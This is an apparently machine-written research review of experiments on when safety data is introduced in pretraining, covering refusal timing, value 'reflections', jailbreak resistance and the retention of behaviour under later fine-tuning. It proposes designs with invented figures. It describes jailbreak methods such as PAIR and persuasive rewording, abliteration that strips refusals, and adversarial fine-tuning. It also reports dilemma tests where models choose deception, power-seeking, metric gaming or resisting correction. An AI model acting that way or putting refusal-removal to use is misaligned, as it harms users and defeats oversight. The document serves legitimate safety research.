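The start at 60% gives the best result, even though a token of either kind of text has the same effect early and late in training. There might also be an ideal amount of safety data. If too many refusals and rewritten passages left the model with less varied text to learn from, the models that started later could do better because they trained on an amount closer to the ideal.

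The reply applies only to the results that favour the middle of training. The case for a critical period depends most on the results that favour an early start, and these mostly follow the order of the doses: SafeBeam on the first three tests, the probe scores, and the 60% start's poorer results after the maths fine-tuning. A larger dose is still enough to explain them. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that starting at 0% is not always best, and much weaker evidence that safety data works better early than late.

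The two versions of the paper also summarise the finding differently. According to the January abstract, earlier interventions generally make models more robust, but the results in that version favour starting at 20% or 60% under ordinary sampling. In the February version, the best starting time depends on the decoding method, which fits the results better. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, cite the study as showing that safety interventions have more impact the earlier they begin. Minder and colleagues, who matched the training tokens in their own comparison of early and late exposure, cite it in much the same way. Both citations repeat the claim in the January abstract, so they are not further evidence for an early window.

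### Short exposures of equal dose

The most direct fix is to give every model the same short exposure and vary only when it starts. With the same 600-billion-token schedule, an experimenter could use a 60-billion-token window in which a tenth of the text is refusals, so that each model sees 6 billion tokens of refusals. The window would open at the same three points as in the original sweep. Each model would then train for another 120 billion tokens without refusals before the test.

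| Onset | Window | Training without refusals afterwards | Tested at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 60 billion | 120 billion | 180 billion |
| 20% | 120 to 180 billion | 120 billion | 300 billion |
| 60% | 360 to 420 billion | 120 billion | 540 billion |

The last test comes just before the learning rate starts to fall. Dose, concentration and horizon are now the same for all three models. As in the design for misaligned documents, the exposed models branch from one long run. That run can serve as the control for all of them if a tenth of its text is neutral dialogues, such as a customer asking a librarian for a book. During each exposed model's window, refusals replace these dialogues, and everything else stays the same. The experimenter compares each exposed model with the long run at the same point in training.

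This takes 540 billion tokens for the long run and 180 billion for each exposed model, or 1,080 billion in total. Four separate runs of 600 billion tokens would take 2,400 billion, so the tokens saved would be enough to train a second full set with a different random seed.

An easier fix would keep the original starting times and raise the concentration of later doses. The model that starts receiving safety data 20% of the way through pretraining would need 1.25 times the original share, and the one that starts at 60% would need 2.5 times. The totals would match, but concentration would vary with onset, and Liu and colleagues found that the two interact. Every exposure would also still run to the end of training, so no training would follow it.

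To test whether filtering matters, the experimenter can repeat the 20% exposure on a model whose first 120 billion tokens were unfiltered web text, and compare it with a control that has the same history. If refusals work equally well after filtered and unfiltered text, the filtered start does not explain the benefit. The tags should be tested in a separate set of windows, where the control trains on the same harmful passages without tags. Otherwise the experiment would again mix the effect of the tags with the effect of the harmful text.

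Suppose that after the maths fine-tuning, the exposures at 0%, 20% and 60% lower the attack success rate by 10, 16 and 8 points relative to their controls, and that repeated runs give similar figures. Refusals would then have worked best after an initial period of general learning, and neither dose nor forgetting could explain it. The experimenter could next double the dose at 60% to 12 billion tokens. If that also lowered the rate by 16 points, the window at 20% would be sensitive but not critical. If the effect levelled off well below 16 points however large the dose, the case for a critical period would be much stronger. If all three exposures had the same effect from the start, the pattern in the original sweep probably came from the amount of safety data, the filtered text or chance.

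## The same value reflections from the start or only at the end

In the sweep by Sam and colleagues, an earlier start always meant more safety data, but Minder and colleagues kept the amount equal. They inserted the same short moral comments either throughout pretraining or only at its end, then gave all models identical post-training. Comments from the start led to better choices in moral dilemmas, while comments at the end protected at least as well against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The researchers conclude that developers must shape values early, but their results support a weaker claim because none of their models stopped receiving the comments partway through training.

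### Moral comments inside web pages

The method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, begins with a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as privacy, deception and the concentration of power. The researchers define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything a speaker writes. They think that web text teaches a model many personas and that post-training normally builds an assistant from them. They wanted pretraining to include one persona that follows the constitution, so that post-training would only have to attach the assistant to it.

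They took 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, an open collection of pretraining text, and scored every document with the harm classifier that Maini and colleagues had built for SafeLM. They added a comment, which they call a reflection, to every document that scored 3 or more out of 5. They also added reflections to an equal volume of harmless documents, because otherwise the persona would have appeared only next to harmful text. Together these made up about 10% of all documents. A mid-sized language model wrote the reflections in the first person, with the constitution in its prompt. For example, partway through an advertisement for stolen passwords, the persona might object that the owners never agreed to this and cite the article on privacy. The 51.4 million reflections averaged 53 tokens each and totaled 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training text.

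Each reflection comes at a random point in its document, after a special marker that also begins the assistant's answers in post-training. The researchers prevented the model from using a reflection to predict the text after it, so the reflections did not affect how the model learned to continue the web page.

The harm scores were unreliable. The researchers had a stronger model re-rate a sample of documents with the top score, and it confirmed about 3% as severe and judged 61% to be harmless. Typical false alarms were source code and safety data sheets. This mattered little for the reflections, since harmless documents received them too, but it makes the experiment a poor test of filtering.

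### Equal training tokens through a masked loss

Minder and colleagues compared five versions, or arms, of the same training run.

| Arm | Main part of pretraining | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | No reflections | No reflections |
| Filtered | No reflections, no learning from harmful documents | Same as before |
| Throughout ("token zero") | Reflections in 10% of documents | Same as before |
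| End only ("midtraining") | No reflections | All the reflections |
| Throughout and end | Reflections in 10% of documents | All the reflections again |

A reflection makes sense only after the document it comments on, so the model that gets reflections only at the end has to process those documents a second time. If it also learned from them a second time, it would train on more web text than the other models, and that could account for any difference between them.

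The researchers solved this by masking the loss. The loss is the prediction error that training reduces, and normally every token adds to it. A masked token still serves as context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. For example, if a 1,000-token document has a 50-token reflection, the model in the throughout arm learns from all 1,050 tokens together. The model in the end-only arm learns from the 1,000 document tokens during ordinary pretraining, then processes the document again at the end with those tokens masked and learns only from the 50 reflection tokens. Both models therefore learn from the same 1,050 tokens, once each.

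The published step counts fit this description. The larger end-only model's final stage branched off from the vanilla run at step 225,000 and lasted 72,895 steps, according to its model card, dlab-spp's *mt-3b-base*. The vanilla run had 29,313 steps left at that point. Showing again the roughly 42 million annotated documents from before the branch, at 960 per step, takes about 43,600 more steps, which brings the total to almost exactly the length of the stage.

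The two arms still differ in several ways. The end-only model received 17% more weight updates because the repeated documents took up extra steps. Its reflections were also far more concentrated, making up very roughly 5% of the tokens it learned from in the final stage. It was trained on them while the learning rate was falling to zero, whereas the throughout arm was trained on most of its reflections at the peak learning rate.

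All five models then trained on the same 300,000 short conversations, a tenth of them about safety. The model that had written the reflections also wrote the answers in these conversations, again with the constitution in its prompt, so the post-training data closely resembled the reflections in style and content.

### Results on values

The researchers first measured how well the models followed the constitution. They wrote 678 questions with four possible actions each, only one of which complies with the relevant article. In one question, the organiser of a composting scheme wants more households to sign up. The right answer is to share the real data on landfill savings, while enrolling everyone by default, giving presents before asking, and shaming the neighbours all count as manipulation. The models were not shown the constitution during the test. The 217 questions that a small reference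 model could not reliably answer form a hard subset.

Asked outright, these small models picked whichever option came first about 95% of the time. To cancel this bias, Minder and colleagues showed each question in four orders, so that every option occupied every position once. The score of an option *o* is

*s*(*o*) = ℓ₁(*o*) + ℓ₂(*o*) + ℓ₃(*o*) + ℓ₄(*o*)

where ℓᵣ(*o*) is the log-probability of the letter beside that option in order *r*. The option with the highest total counts as the model's choice. This measures a leaning, which in these models was too weak to determine what they would actually have answered.

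The second test was AIRiskDilemmas, a set of two-choice scenarios that the training data never targeted. The misalignment score is the share of dilemmas in which the model chooses a risky action, such as deceiving someone or seeking power. The original risk labels came from a single automated pass, and a recheck found fewer than half of them clearly correct. The researchers kept only those, but they report that the models ranked in the same order on the full set.

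The larger models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. After post-training, the throughout model answered 66.7% of the constitution questions correctly and the vanilla model 55.2%. Guessing would give 25%. In the dilemmas, the throughout model chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the vanilla model and about 19 points less often than the end-only model. So 2.7 billion tokens of moral commentary at the end of pretraining had no measurable benefit on the dilemmas. The throughout model's advantage was largest for deception, gaming a metric, seeking power and violating privacy, but the vanilla model behaved best on resisting correction by humans.

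The models also ranked the 16 values differently. Both models with reflections throughout put truthfulness and justice at the top, while the other three favoured learning and creativity. The constitution does not rank its values, so the researchers had another model infer a partial order from it. The rankings from the two models with reflections throughout matched this order on 75% and 65% of pairs, and those from the other three matched it on 28% to 32%, where chance is 50%. With only 16 values to rank, none of these figures differs significantly from chance, so the dilemma scores are much better evidence.

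Adding value-laden documents late in training worked for Tice and colleagues, but their documents described the same scenarios as the test. Reflections on ordinary web pages have to generalize to dilemmas about AI conduct that they never mention. Perhaps late data can teach a model what to do in particular cases, while broader values need longer or earlier exposure.

### Jailbreaks, and what changed after a preliminary post

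The results for jailbreaks were the opposite. All three models with reflections resisted attacks better than the vanilla and filtered ones, but the two with a concentrated final stage of reflections did better than the one with reflections only spread throughout. Minder and colleagues suggest that late reflections strengthen the refusals learned in post-training, either because they are recent or through some effect of the cooldown. Direct requests and role-play templates succeeded less than 1% of the time on average over the five models, so the reflections helped mostly against harder attacks. The exception was PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. It succeeded 45% of the time, and the reflections helped less against it.

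In an earlier post, from May 2026, Minder and colleagues reported the opposite ranking for their smaller models, which had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The throughout model was safer than the end-only model, with an average attack success rate of 1.7%, which was 63% below the baseline. They presented this as evidence that it matters to align a model from the first token.

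Chloe Li, who led a study of midtraining on value-related documents, asked in the comments whether the difference was statistically significant. The researchers added confidence intervals, which overlapped for the two arms. They argued that the signal was still clear because the end-only model failed on one kind of attack, while the throughout model had no weak spot. Li replied that this rested on a single benchmark of persuasively reworded requests. The baseline and the throughout model both scored 0% on it, and the end-only model scored about 6%. The benchmark has 50 requests in the full paper, so 6% is three requests if the post used the same ones. The researchers eventually agreed that the tests were saturated, meaning that the scores were so close to zero that they left little room for differences.

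For the full paper, the researchers added three benchmarks, including PAIR, and sampled five answers to most requests, counting the worst. The 1.7-billion-weight models now had average rates between 13.9% and 19.4%. Early reflections no longer had an advantage, and the end-only model did as well or slightly better. The researchers also reported on two variants that Li had suggested. One combines early and late reflections. The other, which puts reflections only on harmless documents, worked less well.

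The claim that values must come early has therefore lost its first evidence and now depends on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, which were not part of the post. It is still worth taking seriously, because the dilemmas come from another group and the difference is large. But this history shows that a conclusion about timing can easily change with the test, so a replication should choose its tests in advance.

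The split between values and jailbreaks also held under a more direct intervention, *abliteration*, which removes the direction in a model's internal activity that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and with it most of the model's ability to refuse. Abliteration made all five models vulnerable, and those with reflections lost the most. The two models with early reflections still kept their lead on the constitution questions and the dilemmas. Refusals seem to be like the shuffled labels in the image experiments, which a network can learn late, but the value choices fit that comparison less well.

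### Why the gap grew with scale

| Lead of "throughout" over "end only" | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All constitution questions | About 9 points | Similar |
| Hard constitution questions | About 7 points | About 14 points |
| Fewer risky choices in dilemmas | About 4 points | About 19 points |
| Jailbreak resistance | None, or slightly behind | None, or slightly behind |

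Minder and colleagues infer that the benefit of starting early grows with the pretraining budget. That would matter a great deal, since developers train far larger models on far more text. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two differed in several ways. The larger one had almost twice as many weights and was trained on five times as much text, with about five times as many reflections. Much more training also followed its early reflections.

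The smaller models may have been too weak for the tests. On the constitution questions, the end-only model scored 28% and the vanilla model 26%, barely above chance. On the hard subset, only the throughout model beat chance, at 35%. In the dilemmas, all five models chose a risky action between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time and ranked the values in much the same order. Random choice would also pick a risky action more than half the time, because some dilemmas offer two. If a model cannot follow a dilemma, its values will not affect its answer, so a null result at this size is weak evidence about timing. Anyone planning a timing sweep on small models should first check that the disposition can be measured in them.

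There are fewer independent runs than arms. The end-only model continues the vanilla run, and the model with reflections both throughout and at the end continues the throughout run. Apart from the filtered model, the comparison at each size is therefore between two pretraining runs. The two models with early reflections agree, which is encouraging, but they share their first 225,000 steps, so any chance effect from those steps would be present in both. The published intervals reflect the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. A gap of 19 points is unlikely to come from chance variation between runs, though only repeated runs could rule that out.

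### Post-training as a condition

Most of the difference appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the larger throughout model answered 52.1% of the constitution questions correctly and the vanilla model 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the throughout model was only 2.8 points better. Identical post-training then widened these gaps to 11.5 and 18.2 points.

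The effect of the early reflections also depended on the kind of post-training. When the researchers post-trained on the same conversations with their original answers, the reflections no longer made a clear difference in the dilemmas. They call the missing step *persona binding*, in which post-training connects the assistant to the persona from pretraining. In their account, this happens only if the post-training answers resemble what that persona wrote. In the preliminary post, changing the marker before the assistant's answers was enough to cancel the benefit against jailbreaks, but the marker made little difference in the full paper, where the answers were closely matched.

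To check whether reflections had carried over from pretraining, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a given article, then asked the models questions that called for it. The vanilla model never cited the missing article. The throughout model still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, so it was drawing on reflections from pretraining. The same test on the end-only model would show whether late reflections carry over equally well.

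Before post-training, the concentrated final stage lowered the throughout model's misalignment score from 67.1% to 56.9%, but it had little effect on a model without earlier reflections. Together with the widening gaps after post-training, this suggests that early reflections mainly change how a model responds to later value-laden training, much as a speech model that had once known German relearned it faster. The small gaps in the base models could have a simpler explanation, though. The researchers tested these models on plain text, without the marker that had always preceded the persona's reflections, so the questions may not have elicited the persona. Retesting the base models with the marker would help to decide between the two explanations.

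A timing experiment therefore needs more than one kind of post-training. An experiment with only ordinary post-training would have found almost no effect of timing on the dilemmas, and one with only matched post-training could not have shown whether the effect depends on that kind of post-training.

### The missing early-only arm

Minder and colleagues compare reflections throughout training with reflections only at the end, though they describe the comparison as early against late. According to the model card for the throughout model, dlab-spp's *t0-3b-base*, the reflections run "throughout the entire pretraining run". None of the five arms stopped the reflections early, and neither did any of the seven variants that the researchers trained at the smaller size, which changed the content of the reflections, their place in the document, the choice of documents or the loss. Without an early-only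 arm, the experiments can't show where in training a critical period lies, or whether there is one. The whole benefit might have come from reflections in the first tenth of training or from those in the middle, or the model might have needed steady exposure over a long period.

The comparison rules out some explanations. Both models received the same dose of reflections. Recency should have helped the end-only model, because its reflections all came in the last stage, while those in the throughout model came on average about 250 billion tokens before the end of pretraining. The end-only model still did worse on values, which is more informative than a better result would have been. A loss of general ability doesn't explain the difference either. Both models with the extra final stage scored slightly lower on ability tests, but the one that had also received reflections throughout kept its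 advantage on values.

The preliminary post contains some evidence that the falling learning rate did not stop the end-only model from learning the reflections. At the end of pretraining, the small end-only model predicted the reflections better than the throughout model did and had a lower error on the post-training conversations, so it had learned what the persona writes, at least as text. It is unknown whether the larger model had too, and a low learning rate might still limit how deeply such learning affects other behaviour.

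Because of the masked loss, the two arms also differed in when the model learned a document relative to the reflection on it. The model learned both in the same step in the throughout arm, but in the end-only arm it had usually learned the document long before. A variant at the smaller size suggests that this could matter. When the researchers kept the reflections throughout but masked the harmful documents around them, scores on the constitution questions fell close to those of the vanilla model. The comparison with the end-only arm is imperfect, because the variant never learned from the harmful documents at all. Still, a reflection may work best while the model is learning the text it comments on, which would put the end-only arm at a disadvantage unrelated to the model's age. To test this, an experimenter could hold back the annotated documents until the final stage and then train on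 each document and its reflection together. A control would receive the same documents equally late, without reflections.

Much of an early-only arm already exists, because the researchers released checkpoints from their runs. An experimenter could take the vanilla and throughout models at step 125,000, about halfway through training, and continue each one twice, once with reflections and once without.

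| | Reflections in the second half | No reflections in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections in the first half | Throughout | Early only |
| No reflections in the first half | Late half | None |

The early-only and late-half models would receive nearly equal doses at the same concentration, and neither would need masked documents. dlab-spp published the models' weights but not the optimiser state, so the runs could not resume exactly where they left off. All four branches would share this flaw, so comparing them would still be fair.

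Recency again favours the late-half model. If the early-only model still made safer choices after identical post-training, that would be good evidence for at least a sensitive period in the first half of training. If the late-half model did as well as the throughout model, exposure in the first half would not be necessary, and the end-only arm's failure would have to come from the final stage itself, such as its falling learning rate or its masked documents. If each half gave about half of the benefit, the amount of exposure at a normal learning rate would matter more than its timing.

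## Testing how long early-learned behaviour survives later fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues compared their models directly after post-training. But anyone can fine-tune a model further once its weights are published, and two models that score equally at release may then lose a disposition at very different speeds. Feng and colleagues tested whether earlier exposure slows this kind of loss. They taught their models about music or how to follow instructions rather than values, but the same design can be used to study dispositions.

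### Pretraining, post-training and a third stage

The researchers pretrained each model on C4, a collection of web text, and post-trained it on a much smaller target set, either MusicPile, which contains texts about music, or FLAN, a set of instructions with answers. They then fine-tuned the model on other data, such as chemistry texts, and measured how much of the target set it had forgotten.

They varied *λ*, the fraction of the target set also mixed into pretraining, between 0 and 1. At *λ* = 0.5, a model trained on half of the target texts once during pretraining, and at *λ* = 1 it trained on all of them once. Most models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. A larger version had 1 billion weights and was pretrained on 20 billion. The full target set had 300 million tokens, so even at *λ* = 1 it made up only 3% of the smaller models' pretraining text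 and 1.5% of the larger models'.

Models this small score close to chance on many tests, so the researchers measured prediction error on unseen target text. The immediate loss is the error straight after post-training, and the retained loss is the error on the same text after the third stage. The difference is what the model forgot:

forgetting = retained loss − immediate loss

In the first experiment, they post-trained every small model on music until its error stopped improving, for up to 2 billion tokens. The immediate loss was then almost the same for every *λ*, so a test at that point would not have shown the benefit of a higher *λ*. But after 200 million tokens of chemistry, the models with a higher *λ* had a lower retained loss for target sets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

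These models saw different total amounts of music, because a higher *λ* added music texts to pretraining without removing any from post-training. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass through the target set and varied only how they split it between pretraining and post-training. With 300 million tokens and *λ* = 0.25, for example, 75 million came during pretraining and 225 million during post-training. Moving more of the music into pretraining now made the immediate loss worse but the retained loss better.

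So a model could start the third stage behind another and finish it ahead. Recency can't explain this, since it would favour music seen in post-training. The researchers conclude that splitting the data between the two stages gives the best retention. But they also report that retention improved consistently as *λ* rose, which on its own would favour putting all the data into pretraining. A split is the clearer choice for a developer who wants good performance both at release and after fine-tuning.

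The second experiment is better evidence than the first that timing matters, but the researchers mixed the music throughout pretraining, so they couldn't compare the effects of early and late pretraining. Music was also far more concentrated in post-training, and the learning-rate schedule restarted there.

### The retention frontier

A model can keep an old skill because it learned little of the new one. For example, a model trained on music and then fine-tuned on chemistry with tiny updates will still perform well on music but will barely improve on chemistry. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues trained many versions of each model with different settings and recorded the loss on both subjects. A version is on the frontier if no other version trained by the same method has a lower loss on both.

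Here is an example with invented losses, where lower is better.

| Version | Chemistry loss | Music loss | On its method's frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early music, small updates | 2.4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| No early music, large updates | 2.2 | 2.3 | Yes |
| No early music, poor settings | 2.3 | 2.4 | No |
| Early music, small updates | 2.4 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Early music, large updates | 2.2 | 2.1 | Yes |

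The comparison excludes the settings with smaller updates because large updates gave a lower loss on both music and chemistry. Among the remaining versions, early training on music lowers the music loss at either level of chemistry, so the advantage doesn't come from learning less chemistry.

In the real experiment, early exposure improved the small models' trade-off between remembering the target data and learning the third-stage data in all four combinations of the two. At 1 billion weights, it again helped when the target was music, but made no noticeable difference when the target was the instruction data in FLAN. This exception matters here because instruction following is closer to a disposition than knowledge of music is. Early exposure did help when the researchers replaced FLAN with Tulu 3, a newer mixture of conversations, mathematics, code and safety examples. The evidence at this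 size is therefore mixed, and the training settings list only one random seed for pretraining.

Post-training methods also affected retention. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved the frontier further at both model sizes. Replay, which mixes some web text back into post-training, helped the small models but made little difference to this trade-off in the larger ones. A timing experiment should therefore hold such settings fixed. The third stage need not be long, though, because in the larger models the ranking of the methods did not change after the first 6% of fine-tuning.

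Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo-2, a public model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned its instruction-trained version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 of its earlier training examples. It forgot least on the familiar examples, which the base model had predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-trained version predicted equally well, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the others. This agrees with the main result, but familiar examples may also be simpler or more like web text, so this result alone isn't evidence about timing.

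### A linear account of why early exposure helps

The researchers explain their results with a two-layer linear network, closely related to the one in which Kleinman and colleagues found a critical period. The network learns a set of features, each with a strength *σ*. Invariant features need the same strength in all three stages. Inconsistent features need a higher strength in post-training than in the other two. Specialised features matter only for the target data, and inputs in ordinary pretraining and the third stage never activate them.

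During post-training, a feature that needs strength *σ*\* changes roughly according to

change in *σ* ∝ *σ* · (*σ*\*² − *σ*²)

Because of the first factor, a feature with zero strength stays at zero. Without early exposure, the specialised features therefore never develop, and post-training has to change the inconsistent ones instead. The third stage then pushes those back towards their earlier values. If the target data makes up a share *α* of pretraining, a specialised feature that needs strength *β* for that data has an effective strength of *αβ*. This can be enough for the network to learn it. Chemistry texts can't erase the feature because they never activate it.

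The formal proof has a gap, however. It assumes that mixing makes a specialised feature stronger than every inconsistent one:

*αβ* > (1 − *α*)*σ*_pre + *ασ*_post

It also assumes that the strength of an inconsistent feature rises by more than 2*β* between pretraining and post-training. Then *σ*_post is greater than 2*β*, the right-hand side is greater than 2*αβ*, and the inequality cannot hold. If the mixed network instead learns both kinds of feature, the third stage resets the same inconsistent features in both networks and raises their losses equally. The mixed network still finishes ahead, but its lead does not grow. This doesn't match the experiments, so the theory is better read as an illustration than as an explanation.

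It does predict that early exposure protects a behaviour only from later data that doesn't activate the behaviour's features. Fine-tuning on mathematics involves no harmful requests, and early refusals did survive it better in the sweep by Sam and colleagues. Fine-tuning against refusal activates the same features and should overwrite them no matter when the model learned them.

One result suggests that learning a behaviour early does help it last. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares models that learned to reflect on the safety of a response only in post-training with models that learned this in both pretraining and post-training. The behaviour survived harmless fine-tuning in both groups. Under adversarial fine-tuning, it disappeared quickly from the models that learned it only in post-training and lasted longer in the others. But the models that also learned it in pretraining saw more reflections,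 in a wider range of contexts, so the difference may be due to the amount and variety of training rather than its timing.

### Safety text at the very end of pretraining

Feng and colleagues compared pretraining with post-training, so their result doesn't imply that the start of pretraining is better than its end. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (*Similar Models Learn Differently*, 2026) found that the end was better for refusals. They made six copies of one partly pretrained model and trained each on a final 500 million tokens from a different source. Those tokens amounted to between 0.1% and 1% of the earlier pretraining. The sources included ordinary web text, mathematics, writing about norms, and safety text.

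After supervised fine-tuning, the copy with safety text refused no more harmful requests than the copy with web text. Further post-training weakened refusals in both copies, but far less in the one with safety text. The safety text had this effect only when it came in the final window of pretraining, not earlier. The researchers obtained the same result in a second family of models.

This tests dispositions more closely than the music experiment, because it measures refusals and the two copies started from the same level. The result is evidence against an early critical period for durable refusals. Recency may explain it, since the final window comes immediately before post-training. The safety text left an effect that an ordinary refusal test detected only after further training. The speech models that had once known German showed a similar hidden effect in how quickly they relearned it,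 but that effect came from the language they learned early.

### Drift back towards pretraining behaviour

Why does post-training wear off at all? Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and compare the training sets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. In their theory, a small amount of further training moves the model away from each earlier data set by a distance that depends on the size of that set:

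size of the data set × shift away from it ≈ constant

If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the shift away from the alignment data is also about 1,000 times larger. The derivation treats training as data compression and assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the researchers list as a limitation.

In their first experiment, they fine-tuned a model on three equal parts of a data set and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forwards) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backwards). Training loss was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three data sets. For Llama-2 with 7 billion weights and the Alpaca instructions, the losses between the first two copies were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The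 backwards loss may also have been lower because the earlier copies' answers were more predictable, so this is modest evidence that models resist alignment.

The second experiment is closer to a persistence test. The researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama (comparing 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion training tokens).

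None of this shows that data has a more lasting effect on a model because it comes early. The theory depends on the amount of data and treats the data sets as one combined collection, so it ignores their order. Ji and colleagues also did not test elasticity throughout pretraining. Volume is not the only factor, though, because Feng and colleagues found that retention varied with how they divided a fixed amount of music.

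*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and argues that those differing most from what the aligned model would have answered cause the most reversion. Persistence tests should therefore use the same opposing examples, in the same order, for every model.

### Filtering out what a model could return to

If models drift back towards their pretraining, removing unwanted material from the pretraining text should have a more lasting effect than suppressing what they learned from it afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out documents about hazardous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They measured what the models knew with questions that serve as a proxy for the dangerous information.

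The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid a safeguard they had added after pretraining. However, the filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

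O'Brien and colleagues also varied the strength of the filter in the main part of pretraining and in midtraining. The strong filter removed every document with two or more terms from a list. The weak filter used a second model to check those documents and put the harmless ones back. The table gives the average score on two versions of the knowledge test, before any attempt to restore the knowledge.

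| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% |
| Strong | Strong | 29.9% |
| Strong | Weak | 30.4% |
| Weak | Strong | 31.0% |
| Weak | Weak | 30.5% |

All four filtered models score within about one point of each other, a difference too small to show that either stage matters more. Each of them also had a filter in both stages. Testing when exposure matters would require filtering only the first stage in one model and only the second in another. The researchers released checkpoints from the end of main pretraining, with and without filtering, so much of the work for that experiment is already done. The experiment would also need the fine-tuning test, since two models with equal scores might recover the knowledge at different speeds.

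This durability does not seem to extend to dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data with harmful text in general removed, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that knowledge of a technical subject comes from a small number of documents and is hard to reconstruct without them. A model can try to comply with a harmful request, or write something toxic, without precise knowledge. The 300-million-token figure is therefore evidence about missing facts, and it would be a mistake to expect early training in refusal to be as durable.

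### Longer-pretrained models are easier to disturb

Another problem with starting a persistence test from different checkpoints is that the checkpoints may react differently to fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a public model with about 1 billion weights. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about as well as the one from 1.5 trillion.

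These checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at a lower rate. To remove this confound, the researchers trained new models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise or fine-tuning worsened its predictions of web text.

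Springer and colleagues explain this with the same kind of linear network that Feng and colleagues later used. In Springer's account, longer pretraining adds features that fine-tuning can then distort. In Feng's, fine-tuning never activates the specialised features.

Pretraining for longer doesn't always make the final model worse. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduced the damage, though the model sometimes learned the new task less well. A model with 7 billion weights showed no decline in performance up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. These experiments also measured general abilities, not dispositions. Still, the TinyLlama results suggest that safety training may also wear off faster at later checkpoints, so an experimenter has to rule this out before concluding that a disposition lasted longer because it was learned early.

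### Halving a disposition from different checkpoints

The checkpoint test starts with copies of one model taken after 50, 200 and 500 billion tokens of pretraining, all from a stretch with a constant learning rate. Researchers train each copy on refusals until it refuses 80% of a fixed set of harmful requests that it hasn't trained on. They then fine-tune it on examples that oppose refusal, test it at regular intervals, and record the half-life, which is the number of these examples it takes to bring the refusal rate down to 40%.

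When the later fine-tuning data opposes the early-learned disposition, a half-life is a more suitable measure than a frontier. Learning the new behaviour means losing the old one, so there is no range of trade-offs to plot. A frontier is useful when the new data is unrelated to the old behaviour, because it shows how well a model can do both.

As with savings, the test needs an unrelated behaviour for comparison, such as ending every answer with a one-line summary. The experimenter teaches this habit to separate copies, up to the same 80%, and then trains against it in the same way. Suppose the results are as follows, with all numbers invented.

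| Checkpoint | Half-life of refusal | Half-life of the summary habit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion tokens | 600 examples | 500 examples | 1.2 |
| 200 billion tokens | 480 examples | 400 examples | 1.2 |
| 500 billion tokens | 300 examples | 250 examples | 1.2 |

Refusals learned at 50 billion tokens last twice as long as those learned at 500 billion. The summary habit shows the same decline, so the later model is easier to change, and the result is not evidence of a sensitive period for refusal. If the habit's half-life were 400 examples at every checkpoint, the ratio of refusal's half-life to the habit's would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 to 0.75, and refusal itself would be less durable when learned late.

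The starting refusal rates have to match closely. Ji and colleagues found that the scores of models with more safety training fell faster at first, so a copy that starts at 95% may have a shorter half-life than one that starts at 80% for that reason alone. Very high rates can also hide differences, as they did in the saturated jailbreak tests, although comparing the probability each model assigns to a refusal would reveal them. If copies without the refusal training already refuse 10% of requests, the halfway point between 10% and 80% is 45%, not 40%.

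Copies trained to the same refusal rate have usually seen different numbers of refusals. The copy from 50 billion tokens might need 6,000 refusals to reach 80%, and the one from 500 billion only 2,000. A longer half-life in the earlier copy could then result from training on three times as many examples. Training a second set of copies on 4,000 refusals each, whatever rate they reach, would show whether the ranking depends on matching the rate or the number of examples.

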